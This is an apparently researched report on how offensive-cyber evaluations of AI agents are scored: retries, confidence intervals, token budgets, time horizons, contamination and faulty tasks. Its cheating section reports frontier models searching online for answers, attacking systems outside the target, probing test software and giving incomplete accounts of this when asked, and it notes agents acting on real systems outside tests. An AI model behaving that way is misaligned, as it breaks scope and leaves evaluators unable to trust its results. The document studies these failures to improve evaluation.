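No matching method can determine how much severity should count. Conde and colleagues give 50 points for a critical flaw and 3 for a low-severity one, while the ARTEMIS study gives 8 and 2. Applying the Conde scale to the ARTEMIS study's severity ratings, and ignoring complexity, moves P4 to first place and P1 from first to sixth, while ARTEMIS with several models stays second.

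### Two British trials of AI in defence

AISI and the UK government have also used frontier models to look for flaws in their own systems, but in these trials neither attacked a network that people were using. For AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff spent two weeks testing a staging copy of AISI's research platform, which had the same defences as the working version but no real data. The post refers to flaws in "live systems", which is accurate only in that the working version had the same flaws.

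The staff compared three approaches. A coding agent that read the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit. This approach was the easiest to set up but took the most human time. The second approach used an autonomous agent that started with an ordinary researcher's access. In the third, a security researcher approved each of the model's actions. Both of these approaches found a way to reach other users' data.

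The attack required five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens. This is good evidence that agents can chain together flaws that nobody planted, outside a purpose-built range. However, AISI doesn't report how often agents succeed, and it had no human testers for comparison.

In the trial, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use credentials. Nobody was trying to stop the agent, so the trial did not test how defenders would respond.

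The second trial was larger but further from penetration testing. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly hackathons in which staff from nine government organisations used models to scan public code. The teams spent £13,000 on tokens in a month and reported 407 findings, or about £32 per finding. The count includes weaknesses that other safeguards already covered, and the cost excludes staff time. The most serious findings could have let attackers bypass logins or run their own code, and the organisations have fixed all the critical ones.

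The centre warns that a high benchmark score "does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities". Its trial supports the point about fixing, since agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, and each confirmed flaw still had to go through the normal repair process. But the centre doesn't compare models' benchmark scores with what they found, so the trial can't show how well the scores predict success at finding real vulnerabilities.

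It does report that many models performed about equally well at scanning code once teams had divided the work into small, well-defined tasks. The large differences between scaffolds in the ARTEMIS study also suggest that the choice of model may matter less than the system built around it. But Conde and colleagues found that the choice of model clearly affected results when the scaffold stayed the same. Their agents had to plan a whole test from a web address and a short instruction, so differences between models may matter more when people do less of the planning.

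### What a live test gains and loses

The university network contained things that a range designer might not think to include. In one of its valid findings, ARTEMIS reported that a set of research servers was hosting active malware. The network also had real users, but the ban on phishing prevented both the professionals and the agents from targeting them, so the test left out one of the most common ways into a real organisation.

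The comparison with professionals is more direct than the time estimates for ranges, because people and agents attacked the same machines under nearly the same limits. However, the professionals were ten volunteers with a short deadline. With the normal one or two weeks, they might have outperformed the agents, especially since they were still submitting findings late in their allotted time, while most of the existing agents had stopped within two hours.

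The main drawback of testing on a live network is that the test is hard to repeat. The university fixed every reported flaw before the paper came out, so nobody can test a newer model on the same network and compare it with the original ten professionals. Lin and colleagues hope to build runnable copies of such environments. AISI's staging platform shows that a copy can preserve accidental flaws and real monitoring tools. Researchers could save a copy before repairs begin, reset it after each attempt and allow exploits that would be too disruptive on the original, though they would still have to simulate the users.

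## How attempts, budgets and steps become a score

Each version of ARTEMIS attacked the university network only once, so luck may account for part of its score. Evaluators can reset a puzzle or a range and run the same model again, often with different results. To score the model, they have to decide how many attempts to allow, how many tokens each attempt gets, and whether an unfinished attack earns any credit. These decisions can change the same model's score a lot.

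### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a model completes a task with probability *p* in each attempt, and no attempt affects another. It fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so its chance of succeeding at least once is:

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. If the true success rate per attempt, *p*, is 0.3, ten attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one completion, so the model's failure on most attempts would matter little to an attacker who can retry freely.

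Evaluators score repeated attempts differently. AISI averages its narrow-task results over all attempts, while PACEbench counted a task as solved if any of five attempts found the flag. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task on any given attempt would score 30% by the first method and 83% by the second.

The formula holds for a single task but can be badly wrong when applied to an average over many tasks. On AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 31.7% of the targets in an average attempt. If that had been its success rate on every target, it would have been expected to succeed on 68% of them at least once in three attempts. It reached only 43.9%, because its later successes were mostly on the same targets. Retrying helps only with tasks that a model sometimes solves.

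Retries on a real network may also affect one another. If defenders notice the first attempt and reset the stolen passwords, the second is less likely to succeed.

### What ten attempts can show

Three completions in ten attempts don't prove that the true rate is 30%. A *confidence interval* gives a range of plausible rates. The Wilson interval suits small numbers of pass-or-fail results:

*(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

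Here *p̂* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If evaluators repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook interval assumes that results follow a bell curve, which fails with so few attempts. After ten failures in ten attempts, the interval has zero width, which would imply that the model could never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods on simulated and real data and also settles on Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail results.

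| Model on The Last Ones | Completions in ten attempts | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0–28% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 2–40% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 40–89% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap between 31% and 60%, so both results are compatible with the same true rate, such as 45%. If the versions were equally good, chance would divide their nine completions at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. These twenty attempts alone therefore don't establish that the newer version is better.

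Two models' intervals can overlap even when the difference between their scores is unlikely to be chance. The intervals for Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol just touch at 40%, yet two equally good models would produce such an uneven result only about 2% of the time. Evaluators should therefore test the difference directly instead of comparing intervals by eye.

More attempts would narrow the intervals, but slowly. An evaluator needs about 40 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%, and about 350 to detect one between 60% and 70%. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 costs $85, so these comparisons would cost roughly $3,400 and $30,000 per model.

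Evaluators can save some of this money by no longer testing a task once its result is clear. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method for doing this, which removed between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts in an evaluation of 200 items with ten attempts each. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces an open-source tool for the same purpose. The savings should be largest on tasks that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails, and smallest on a range that it completes about half the time, because that result stays uncertain longest.

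### Thirty-two steps in a row

As with a chain of four machines, the chance of completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones is the product of the chances at each step. If every step works with the same probability *q* whatever happened before, this is:

*P = q³²*

A 30% completion rate requires a *q* of 0.963, and a 60% rate requires 0.984. Under these assumptions, a model can double its completion rate by raising *q* two percentage points. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on a long range. An agent with a *q* of 0.9 would seem very capable on any one step but would finish only about 3% of its attempts.

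The same assumptions predict how far an average attempt gets. The agent completes the first step with probability *q*, the first two with probability *q²*, and so on, so the expected number of steps is:

*q + q² + … + q³²*

With a *q* of 0.963, the expected average is about 18 steps, but AISI observed an average of 22 for the version of Mythos Preview that completed three attempts in ten. The difference comes from the failed attempts, which were expected to end after about 12 steps on average but ended after about 18.

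With only seven failed attempts, this gap could be due to chance. But Claude Opus 4.6 departed from the prediction in the same way. It averaged 16 steps, which under these assumptions implies that it would complete about 22% of its attempts and that its failures would also end after about 12 steps on average. It never finished. The two models' 17 failed attempts averaged about 17 steps, which would be unusual if all steps were equal and independent.

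Unequal step difficulty would easily explain AISI's 30% completion rate and average of 22 completed steps. Both would occur if step 19 worked 30% of the time and every other step always worked. Many other arrangements would fit equally well, so these figures don't identify the hard step. Irregular's ratings of its ten-step APT29 exercise show how much steps can differ. Moving to a second machine is rated 3.4, while collecting files in the next step is rated 0.8.

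The steps are almost certainly also dependent because of how a range is designed, although the averages don't prove it. One administrator's login may open several machines, so finding it can make several later steps much easier. Because such steps succeed or fail together, multiplying their separate probabilities gives the wrong probability of completing them all.

The average step count and the completion rate can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one agent stops after step 24 in every attempt, while another stops after step 10 in six attempts out of ten and finishes the other four. The first agent has the higher average, 24 steps to about 19, but the second has the higher completion rate, 40% to zero. The second is more dangerous to a company under attack, though a developer might find the first more promising, since fixing one weakness could let it finish every time.

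### What larger token budgets bought

For their March 2026 study of token budgets, AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private narrow tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Software condensed the older parts of each transcript so the agents could keep working.

About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Overall, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. At that pace, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt.

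AISI later extended the work to seven benchmarks and published a summary in July. The full study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. It also reused AISI's existing results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and for five models on The Last Ones. Each model had five attempts per task.

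An evaluator can score an agent at many budgets without running separate attempts for each one. McFadyen and colleagues let each attempt run up to a high token limit and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget is the share of attempts that had succeeded by then. *Beyond Success Rate* does the same with dollars. This method assumes that an agent would have worked the same way under the smaller limit, but an agent that knows it is short of tokens might take fewer detours.

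The table gives the average gain between the budget that published evaluations typically use and the study's limit. Where published budgets vary, it uses the largest.

| Test | Typical budget, in tokens | Limit in the study | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
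| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI's summary gives a much larger figure for the two software tests, a rise of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The figures are compatible because the published budgets for those tests can already be large enough to include most of that rise. Any estimate of how much evaluations understate a model's ability therefore needs a stated starting budget.

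The effect was clearer in cybersecurity. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks when they reached 50 million tokens. Newer models solved more of the tasks, more consistently and with fewer tokens. But in the suites that AISI examined task by task, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as level if it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. With so few attempts on a single range, one extra step in one attempt would push the rate above that threshold. The newer Mythos Preview therefore gained no steps between 50 million and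 100 million tokens, and its unfinished attempts were probably stuck. The earlier version was still improving at 100 million tokens, so a larger budget might have helped it more.

In both cyber tests, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and could keep trying if it hadn't. Such feedback is natural for a flag, which is either right or wrong, but an attacker on a live network often doesn't get it. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly raised success by 25 percentage points when they learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they didn't.

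### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can use them all on one attempt or divide them among several. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options on the five tests outside cybersecurity. Splitting the full budget into ten separate attempts, and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded, raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench. On TerminalBench, splitting helped only when the total budget was at least 5 million tokens, because each attempt has to be long enough to make progress. The newest models benefited least from splitting, and Opus 4.6 did better on TerminalBench with one long attempt.

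*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports a related pattern for four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It compares solutions by *Elo*, a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, because if ten attempts are compared with one and all are equally good, the best of the eleven is ten times as likely to be among the ten. A single long attempt gained points faster than this at first and more slowly later. Once it was gaining more slowly, starting again was a better use of tokens than continuing.

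On a range, the crossover can come at a very large token budget. AISI saw no completions of The Last Ones below 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million tokens would have produced none, although they use as many tokens as one attempt of 100 million. At 10 million tokens per attempt, *p* is zero, so the formula for repeated attempts gives zero however many attempts are made.

### The price of one success

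With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's attempts ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. These averages include attempts that ended early, so an attempt that uses its full budget costs more than average.

Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. For attempts that cost *c* on average and succeed with probability *p*, the expected cost per success is:

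*cost per success = c / p*

An attack that costs $85 per attempt and works three times in ten costs about $283 per success. The cost per success also depends on the budget. Almost nothing succeeds on a very small budget, so each success is expensive, while on a very large one the agent spends much of its money continuing attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found that successes cost least at a budget in between. An attacker might choose that budget, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should use a larger one.

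A cheap model can have a low cost per success even if it rarely succeeds. On the narrow tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A range attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs about $1.19, so the model would match the $283 per success if it finished only one attempt in about 240. AISI's ten attempts with the model are too few to show whether it does, because ruling out a success rate that low would take about 700 failures in a row.

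Extra spending also helps with some security work more than others. In *Beyond Success Rate*, agents solved more of Cybench as their budgets rose, mostly because they could explore for longer and recover from mistakes. On BOTS v1, a defensive test, the most expensive runs didn't necessarily score best, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the top score at comparatively low cost.

### How a time horizon works

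A success rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so 60% on one suite can't be compared with 60% on another. A *time horizon* accounts for difficulty by measuring each task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the measure for software work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

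To calculate one, evaluators time people on each task or estimate how long they would take. They then run the model on all the tasks and fit a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to its success rates. One way to write the curve is:

*P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)*

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *s* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts at half-hour tasks, 10 of 20 at two-hour tasks and 4 of 20 at eight-hour tasks. A curve with an *h* of two hours and an *s* of 1 fits these results exactly, so the model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour.

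The 80% horizon depends on the slope as well:

*80% horizon = h / 4^(1/s)*

A second model with the same two-hour horizon at 50% but an *s* of 0.5 has an 80% horizon of seven and a half minutes. It solves more of the very long tasks than the first model but fails more often on short ones. Comparisons of horizons should therefore use the same success rate. A horizon also doesn't measure how long the agent works, which may be much less or much more than the human time.

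### AISI's estimates for cybersecurity

AISI calculates 80% horizons from its narrow tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in a year and the second by about 5.9. The second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

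Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, but the suite was too easy to show by how much. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more (the longest takes 12), and each model solved at least five of them every time. Estimating an 80% horizon precisely requires many tasks that a model solves about 80% of the time, and few in the suite were hard enough. AISI also had few human timings for the six longest tasks, so their stated lengths are less certain than those of shorter tasks.

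AISI knows that the 2.5-million-token limit understates what models can do. It kept the limit to test old and new models under the same conditions, and because without it, models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate horizons. In July it published estimates for 50 million tokens, using a fitting method that keeps the curve from becoming extreme when a model almost never fails. The larger budget raised the horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. Unless AISI added longer tasks after May, the 14-hour figure is longer than any task in the suite and depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

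The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's success on tasks of eight hours or more under the same limit. A likely explanation is that the model failed some shorter tasks. Because the curve can only fall as tasks get longer, those failures would lower the estimate for long tasks too.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40–50 days with the larger budget and 67–91 days with the smaller. Even the longer doubling time is much shorter than the 4.7-month figure (about 143 days), which also used the 2.5-million-token limit. The choice of models and dates evidently affects the trend as much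 as the budget does.

AISI measured how many more tokens agents need for longer tasks by comparing human time with the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens, on 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's. The number of tokens rose in proportion to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. AISI illustrates this with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures can only be very rough, because even with a power of 1 an hour-long task would need 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not the 1,000 times that the illustration implies. Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend. For example, the two models that solved eight-hour tasks did so with 2.5 million tokens.

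### Whose time counts

A time horizon depends on whose completion times are used to calculate it. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found much shorter horizons than METR had found for software. He later agreed that this may be partly because he relied on Cybench's first solve times, which come from the fastest team in each contest. If the fastest team takes 20 minutes and a typical expert takes an hour, using the fastest team's time makes the horizon one-third as long. Petrov and Volkov similarly used times from the top 1% of human teams to calculate a horizon from the Cyber Apocalypse contest.

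If all the task times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon shrinks by that factor and the doubling time doesn't change. Doubling times are therefore easier to compare across studies than horizons, though they still vary. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the research firm Lyptus worked with ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, or 9.8 months since 2019. Lyptus put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at roughly three hours with 2 million tokens. That estimate can't be compared directly with AISI's 80% figures, because the success rates and tasks differ.

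### Why the ranges have no horizon

A 50% horizon describes success across many tasks of different lengths, so one range is not enough to establish it. In six of ten attempts, the newer Mythos Preview completed a range that should take an expert 20 hours, but this doesn't show that its 50% horizon is at least 20 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would also seem to have a horizon that long if The Last Ones were the only range, but not if Doing Life were.

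AISI had only two ranges in May, so it left them out of its horizon estimates. Estimating a horizon for network attacks would require dozens of ranges, from short ones that models nearly always complete to long ones that they rarely complete, along with human completion times for each. Timing three experts on each of 20 ranges, at an average of ten hours per attempt, would alone require 600 hours of expert work.

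## Leaked answers, cheating and faulty tasks

A score only measures attacking skill if the agent passed by carrying out the intended attack. An agent can also pass because it remembers the answer, it broke the rules, or the flag was exposed. Researchers call a test *contaminated* if its tasks or solutions appeared in a model's training data.

### Published solutions

After a contest, players often publish *write-ups* that explain how they solved the challenges, sometimes with the flags, and trainees do the same for practice machines. Developers who train on web text may collect these by accident, and some researchers collect them on purpose. A paper by He and colleagues describes one model trained on 6,188 write-ups from 543 contests between 2017 and 2025, and another trained on 300 from Hack The Box. Training on the larger collection raised a model's average score on three standard puzzle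 suites by 13.1 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from having read about the test challenges themselves.

In 2024, Turtayev and colleagues looked for signs of recall in InterCode-CTF. They told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right within 12 turns. In another run, the agent was working on one task when it used a web address from another. Nine is far fewer than the 81 tasks their best agent solved, but a model may also remember how to solve a puzzle without remembering its flag.

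### What the 71 cases were

The survey by He and colleagues cites what looks like much stronger evidence from *CTFusion*, but it misreports the paper and combines figures from separate experiments. According to the survey, *CTFusion* found 71 cases in which agents recalled flags from training data, and success fell by 29% once the researchers removed them.

In the main experiment, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench and the new challenges from five live contests in summer 2025. Each model ran with two scaffolds and had three attempts per challenge. Average success was 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% in the live contests. The gap is consistent with contamination, but the live contests may also have been harder. CTFtime, a site that tracks contests, gives each contest a weight that is a rough guide to difficulty. The average weight was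 39.6 for the live contests and 31.6 for the contests in NYU CTF Bench. The researchers call their comparison suggestive, not conclusive.

The 71 cases came from a separate experiment, in which the researchers gave one of the scaffolds a web search tool and told it to begin every challenge with a search. Its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. In the logs, the researchers found 63 cases in which the agent copied a flag from a public source and eight in which it used a write-up. *CTFusion* explicitly distinguishes looking up answers during the test, as the agent did here, from remembering them.

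The 29% comes from an experiment without the search tool. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to use any prior knowledge of the challenge, the number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a relative drop of 29%, or 3.9 percentage points. One chart in the survey gives the drop as 29 percentage points, which is impossible because the original success rate was 13.6%.

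Even the correct figure is weak evidence of recall. A model can't reliably ignore what it knows, and the instruction may also have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge. If the results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

Cutting off internet access prevents an agent from looking up a flag, but the agent may still remember the flag from its training data, so memorization needs a different remedy.

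### How newer models got their flags

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined 1,435 attempts by six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The attempts covered 240 challenges from four public collections, including InterCode-CTF and Cybench. Language models labelled each step of the transcripts. Security researchers checked a tenth of the results and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine.

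The agents recovered 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of them, the transcript shows an attack that produced the flag. For another 10.9%, the agent worked out the flag through reasoning, which human reviewers accepted. The remaining 16.2% had neither an attack nor accepted reasoning to support them. Only 17 flags involved recall or an online search, while the task itself exposed 151, which the agents came across without a demonstrated attack.

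Memorized flags therefore explain very few of these successes. But this method can't detect contamination when an agent carries out an attack from a memorized write-up, because the transcript looks like a genuine solution.

Counting only flags obtained through a demonstrated attack lowered the models' scores by about 17 to 23 percentage points and changed their ranking. This correction is too strict because it also excludes the reasoning that reviewers accepted. Removing only the unsupported flags would lower the average score by about 12 points. Some of those flags may also be legitimate, since finding a flag in an unprotected file can be the intended solution to a beginner's puzzle.

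### Private tasks, fresh contests and generated ranges

The simplest protection is to keep solutions private. XBOW publishes its web challenges without official solutions. For *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) solved 30 of these challenges by hand before testing agents on them. GPT-5 solved 19 with each of three scaffolds, as did Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers say this is well short of earlier claims of near-human performance.

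The study had no comparison group of challenges with published solutions, so it doesn't show that agents do worse when they can't have seen the answers. Missing tools also explain some of the failures, since three of the challenges required a web browser, which the agents did not have. And the second version of PentestGPT, also running on Claude Opus 4.5, solved 91% of XBOW's challenges in the study by Deng and colleagues.

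AISI and Irregular keep the tasks themselves private, but each attempt with a closed model normally sends the task text to the company that hosts the model.

Live contests protect against both remembered and published answers until players publish their write-ups. *CTFusion* enters several agents through one team account and forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the agents barely affect the contest. Each challenge still appears unsolved to an agent until that agent solves it. But the contests usually last only a weekend, so researchers can't test next year's model under the same conditions. *CTFusion*'s results also rest on few successes. Judging by the reported percentages, each combination of model and scaffold solved between nine and 17 of 176 live challenges.

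Newly generated ranges protect against memorised routes. RangeFactory, for example, can produce networks that are new to every model, but it builds them from known vulnerabilities, and a model may have memorised how to exploit each one. Memorised exploits matter less on a range than in a puzzle, because the agent still has to find the right machines and connect the attacks. Changing the flags for every attempt, as PACEbench does, takes little effort and is worth doing in any benchmark, but it only stops an agent from submitting a memorised flag.

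Among cyber ranges, public ones such as GOAD are the most exposed to leaked answers, since anyone can publish a walkthrough. AISI's private ranges are much less exposed.

### AISI's analysis of cheating

An agent can break the rules during a test even if the task was kept out of its training data. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its explicit rules, that is meant to reach the goal through a shortcut the task shouldn't allow. An action can meet this definition even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

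AISI used a language model to monitor transcripts from its flag-finding tasks for cheating. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Nobody had prompted them to cheat. Common attempts included searching online for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the software that ran the test.

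More capable models did not consistently cheat more. AISI thinks that how a developer trains a model substantially affects how much it cheats. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the models between them is less certain, because the 475 runs may be five attempts at each of AISI's 95 narrow tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to have similar results.

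These rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded, so they can't simply be subtracted from the models' scores. An agent may try a shortcut, fail, and then solve the task properly. The rates are also lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed cases.

When asked, the models did not consistently admit their cheating attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding. Their written reasoning did not reliably reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of cheating in 40%. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would count as cheating and then went ahead.

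### How much manual review can guarantee

AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, none of the published results came from successful cheating. This is reassuring about obvious cheating, but reviewers can only exclude what they recognise. AISI expects that more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect. It also reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

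A few missed cases of cheating could change a close ranking. GPT-5.5 scored 2.8 points above Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks, a smaller margin than the share of runs in which either model attempted to cheat on the tasks AISI analysed. Missed cases would matter much less for the large gaps between weak and strong models.

The American centre CAISI has had similar problems, and its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* discusses using AI tools to search transcripts for cheating. On Cybench's 40 tasks, CAISI found three solutions by GPT-5 and one by o3 that relied on answers published online. If each model had only one attempt per task, the three GPT-5 solutions would account for 7.5 percentage points of its score.

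CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating. If 1% of runs succeed by cheating, a reviewer who reads 20 random transcripts has an 82% chance of seeing no cheating. Simple automatic filters don't solve this. Milner and colleagues tried to use keywords in the command that first revealed the flag to identify solutions not backed by an attack, but their filter marked 28% of the solutions that were backed by an attack and 29% of those that weren't. A reviewer or a monitoring model has to follow the whole attempt.

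Agents in some 2026 tests, including those described in AISI's *Incident Report*, acted on real systems outside the test, so evaluators now have to restrict internet access and monitor attempts as they happen. But a human attacker can download tools and read about techniques, so an agent without internet access may score lower than it would in a real attack.

### Tasks that don't work as intended

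A faulty task can make an agent look weaker than it is. If a tenth of a suite's tasks are impossible, a perfect agent scores 90%. *CTFusion* identified 26 of the 210 challenges in NYU CTF Bench as apparently faulty, although the suite's creators had checked them by hand. Five of the apparent faults seemed deliberate. The other 21 challenges lacked files or depended on network addresses that no longer worked, and the researchers could repair only about half of them.

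The software around the task can fail too. In the same study, 870 of 2,866 failed attempts ended because a program hung, for example while waiting for input that never came. An agent might avoid some of these failures by choosing its commands better, but a scaffold that recovers from a stuck program could also prevent them. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that a pass rate alone can't show whether better engineering would let the same model solve more tasks.

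A fault that should make a task unsolvable can instead lead to a false success. Milner and colleagues describe two attempts in which the agent couldn't reach the system it needed. One agent produced the flag from its own reasoning, calling the challenge "well-known", and the other found a published solution. A flag-matching test would count both attempts as solved. One of the attempts was on a Cybench task, and in this study Cybench had the lowest success rate, about 36%, and the largest share of unsupported flags, 31%. Unreachable targets may have contributed to both figures, since other evaluations found that frontier models solve nearly all of Cybench.

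Impossible tasks may also encourage agents to break rules. One of the most persistent cheating attempts AISI observed was on a task it had accidentally made unsolvable.

Unintended routes raise scores instead, because an agent can pass without the skill the task was meant to test. CAISI found that on some cyber tasks, agents had crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. The same task can also be a fair test of one model and a poor test of another. In the study by Milner and colleagues, 40% of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved had some solutions with a demonstrated attack and some without. Only five exposed the flag to all six models.

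### Why ranges have more places for faults

A range needs many machines, accounts and connections to work at once, and small risks of a fault add up along a route just as an agent's own risks of failure do. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being impossible, a single-step puzzle can be solved 99% of the time, but a 32-step route can be completed only about 72% of the time. If step 25 is impossible, no agent following the route can complete more than 24 steps, so the later steps go untested, and the scores look the same as if step 25 were merely too hard.

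Larger networks also have more possible unintended routes. A network of 20 machines has 190 pairs, and a wrong setting between any two machines could let an agent skip part of the planned attack. Zero Energy's router error, for example, let the agents skip the intended break-in from outside.

AISI misconfigured the prompt in some of the range attempts covered by its incident report, so the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the permitted scope. AISI is now adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

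Unintended solutions are easier to detect in a range with recorded milestones than in a puzzle that checks only the flag. If an agent reaches the end of the range without passing the middle milestones, it has probably found a route the designers didn't plan, so evaluators know to read its transcript first.

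## Where puzzles and ranges agree and disagree about the same models

A puzzle suite costs far less to run than a range, so it would be useful to know how well a model's puzzle score predicts its performance on a whole network. Few studies have run the same models on both. In those that have, the two kinds of test mostly rank the models in the same order, but the size of the gap between models often differs.

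### Three models on web challenges, machines and a network

Deng and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on XBOW's 104 web challenges, the 13 practice machines and the five Windows servers of GOAD. With GPT-5.2, the second version of PentestGPT typically called the model 12 times for a web challenge, 87 times for a machine and 234 times for GOAD. Each GOAD attempt with that model took about three hours and cost $28.50.

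The table compares this scaffold with the best result from any of four older ones. Every model had its extended reasoning switched on.

| Scaffold and model | Web challenges solved | Machines taken (of 13) | GOAD servers taken (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT v2, Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 12 | 4 |
| PentestGPT v2, GPT-5.2 | 85% | 12 | 4 |
| PentestGPT v2, Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 11 | 3 |
| Best older scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 9 | 2 |
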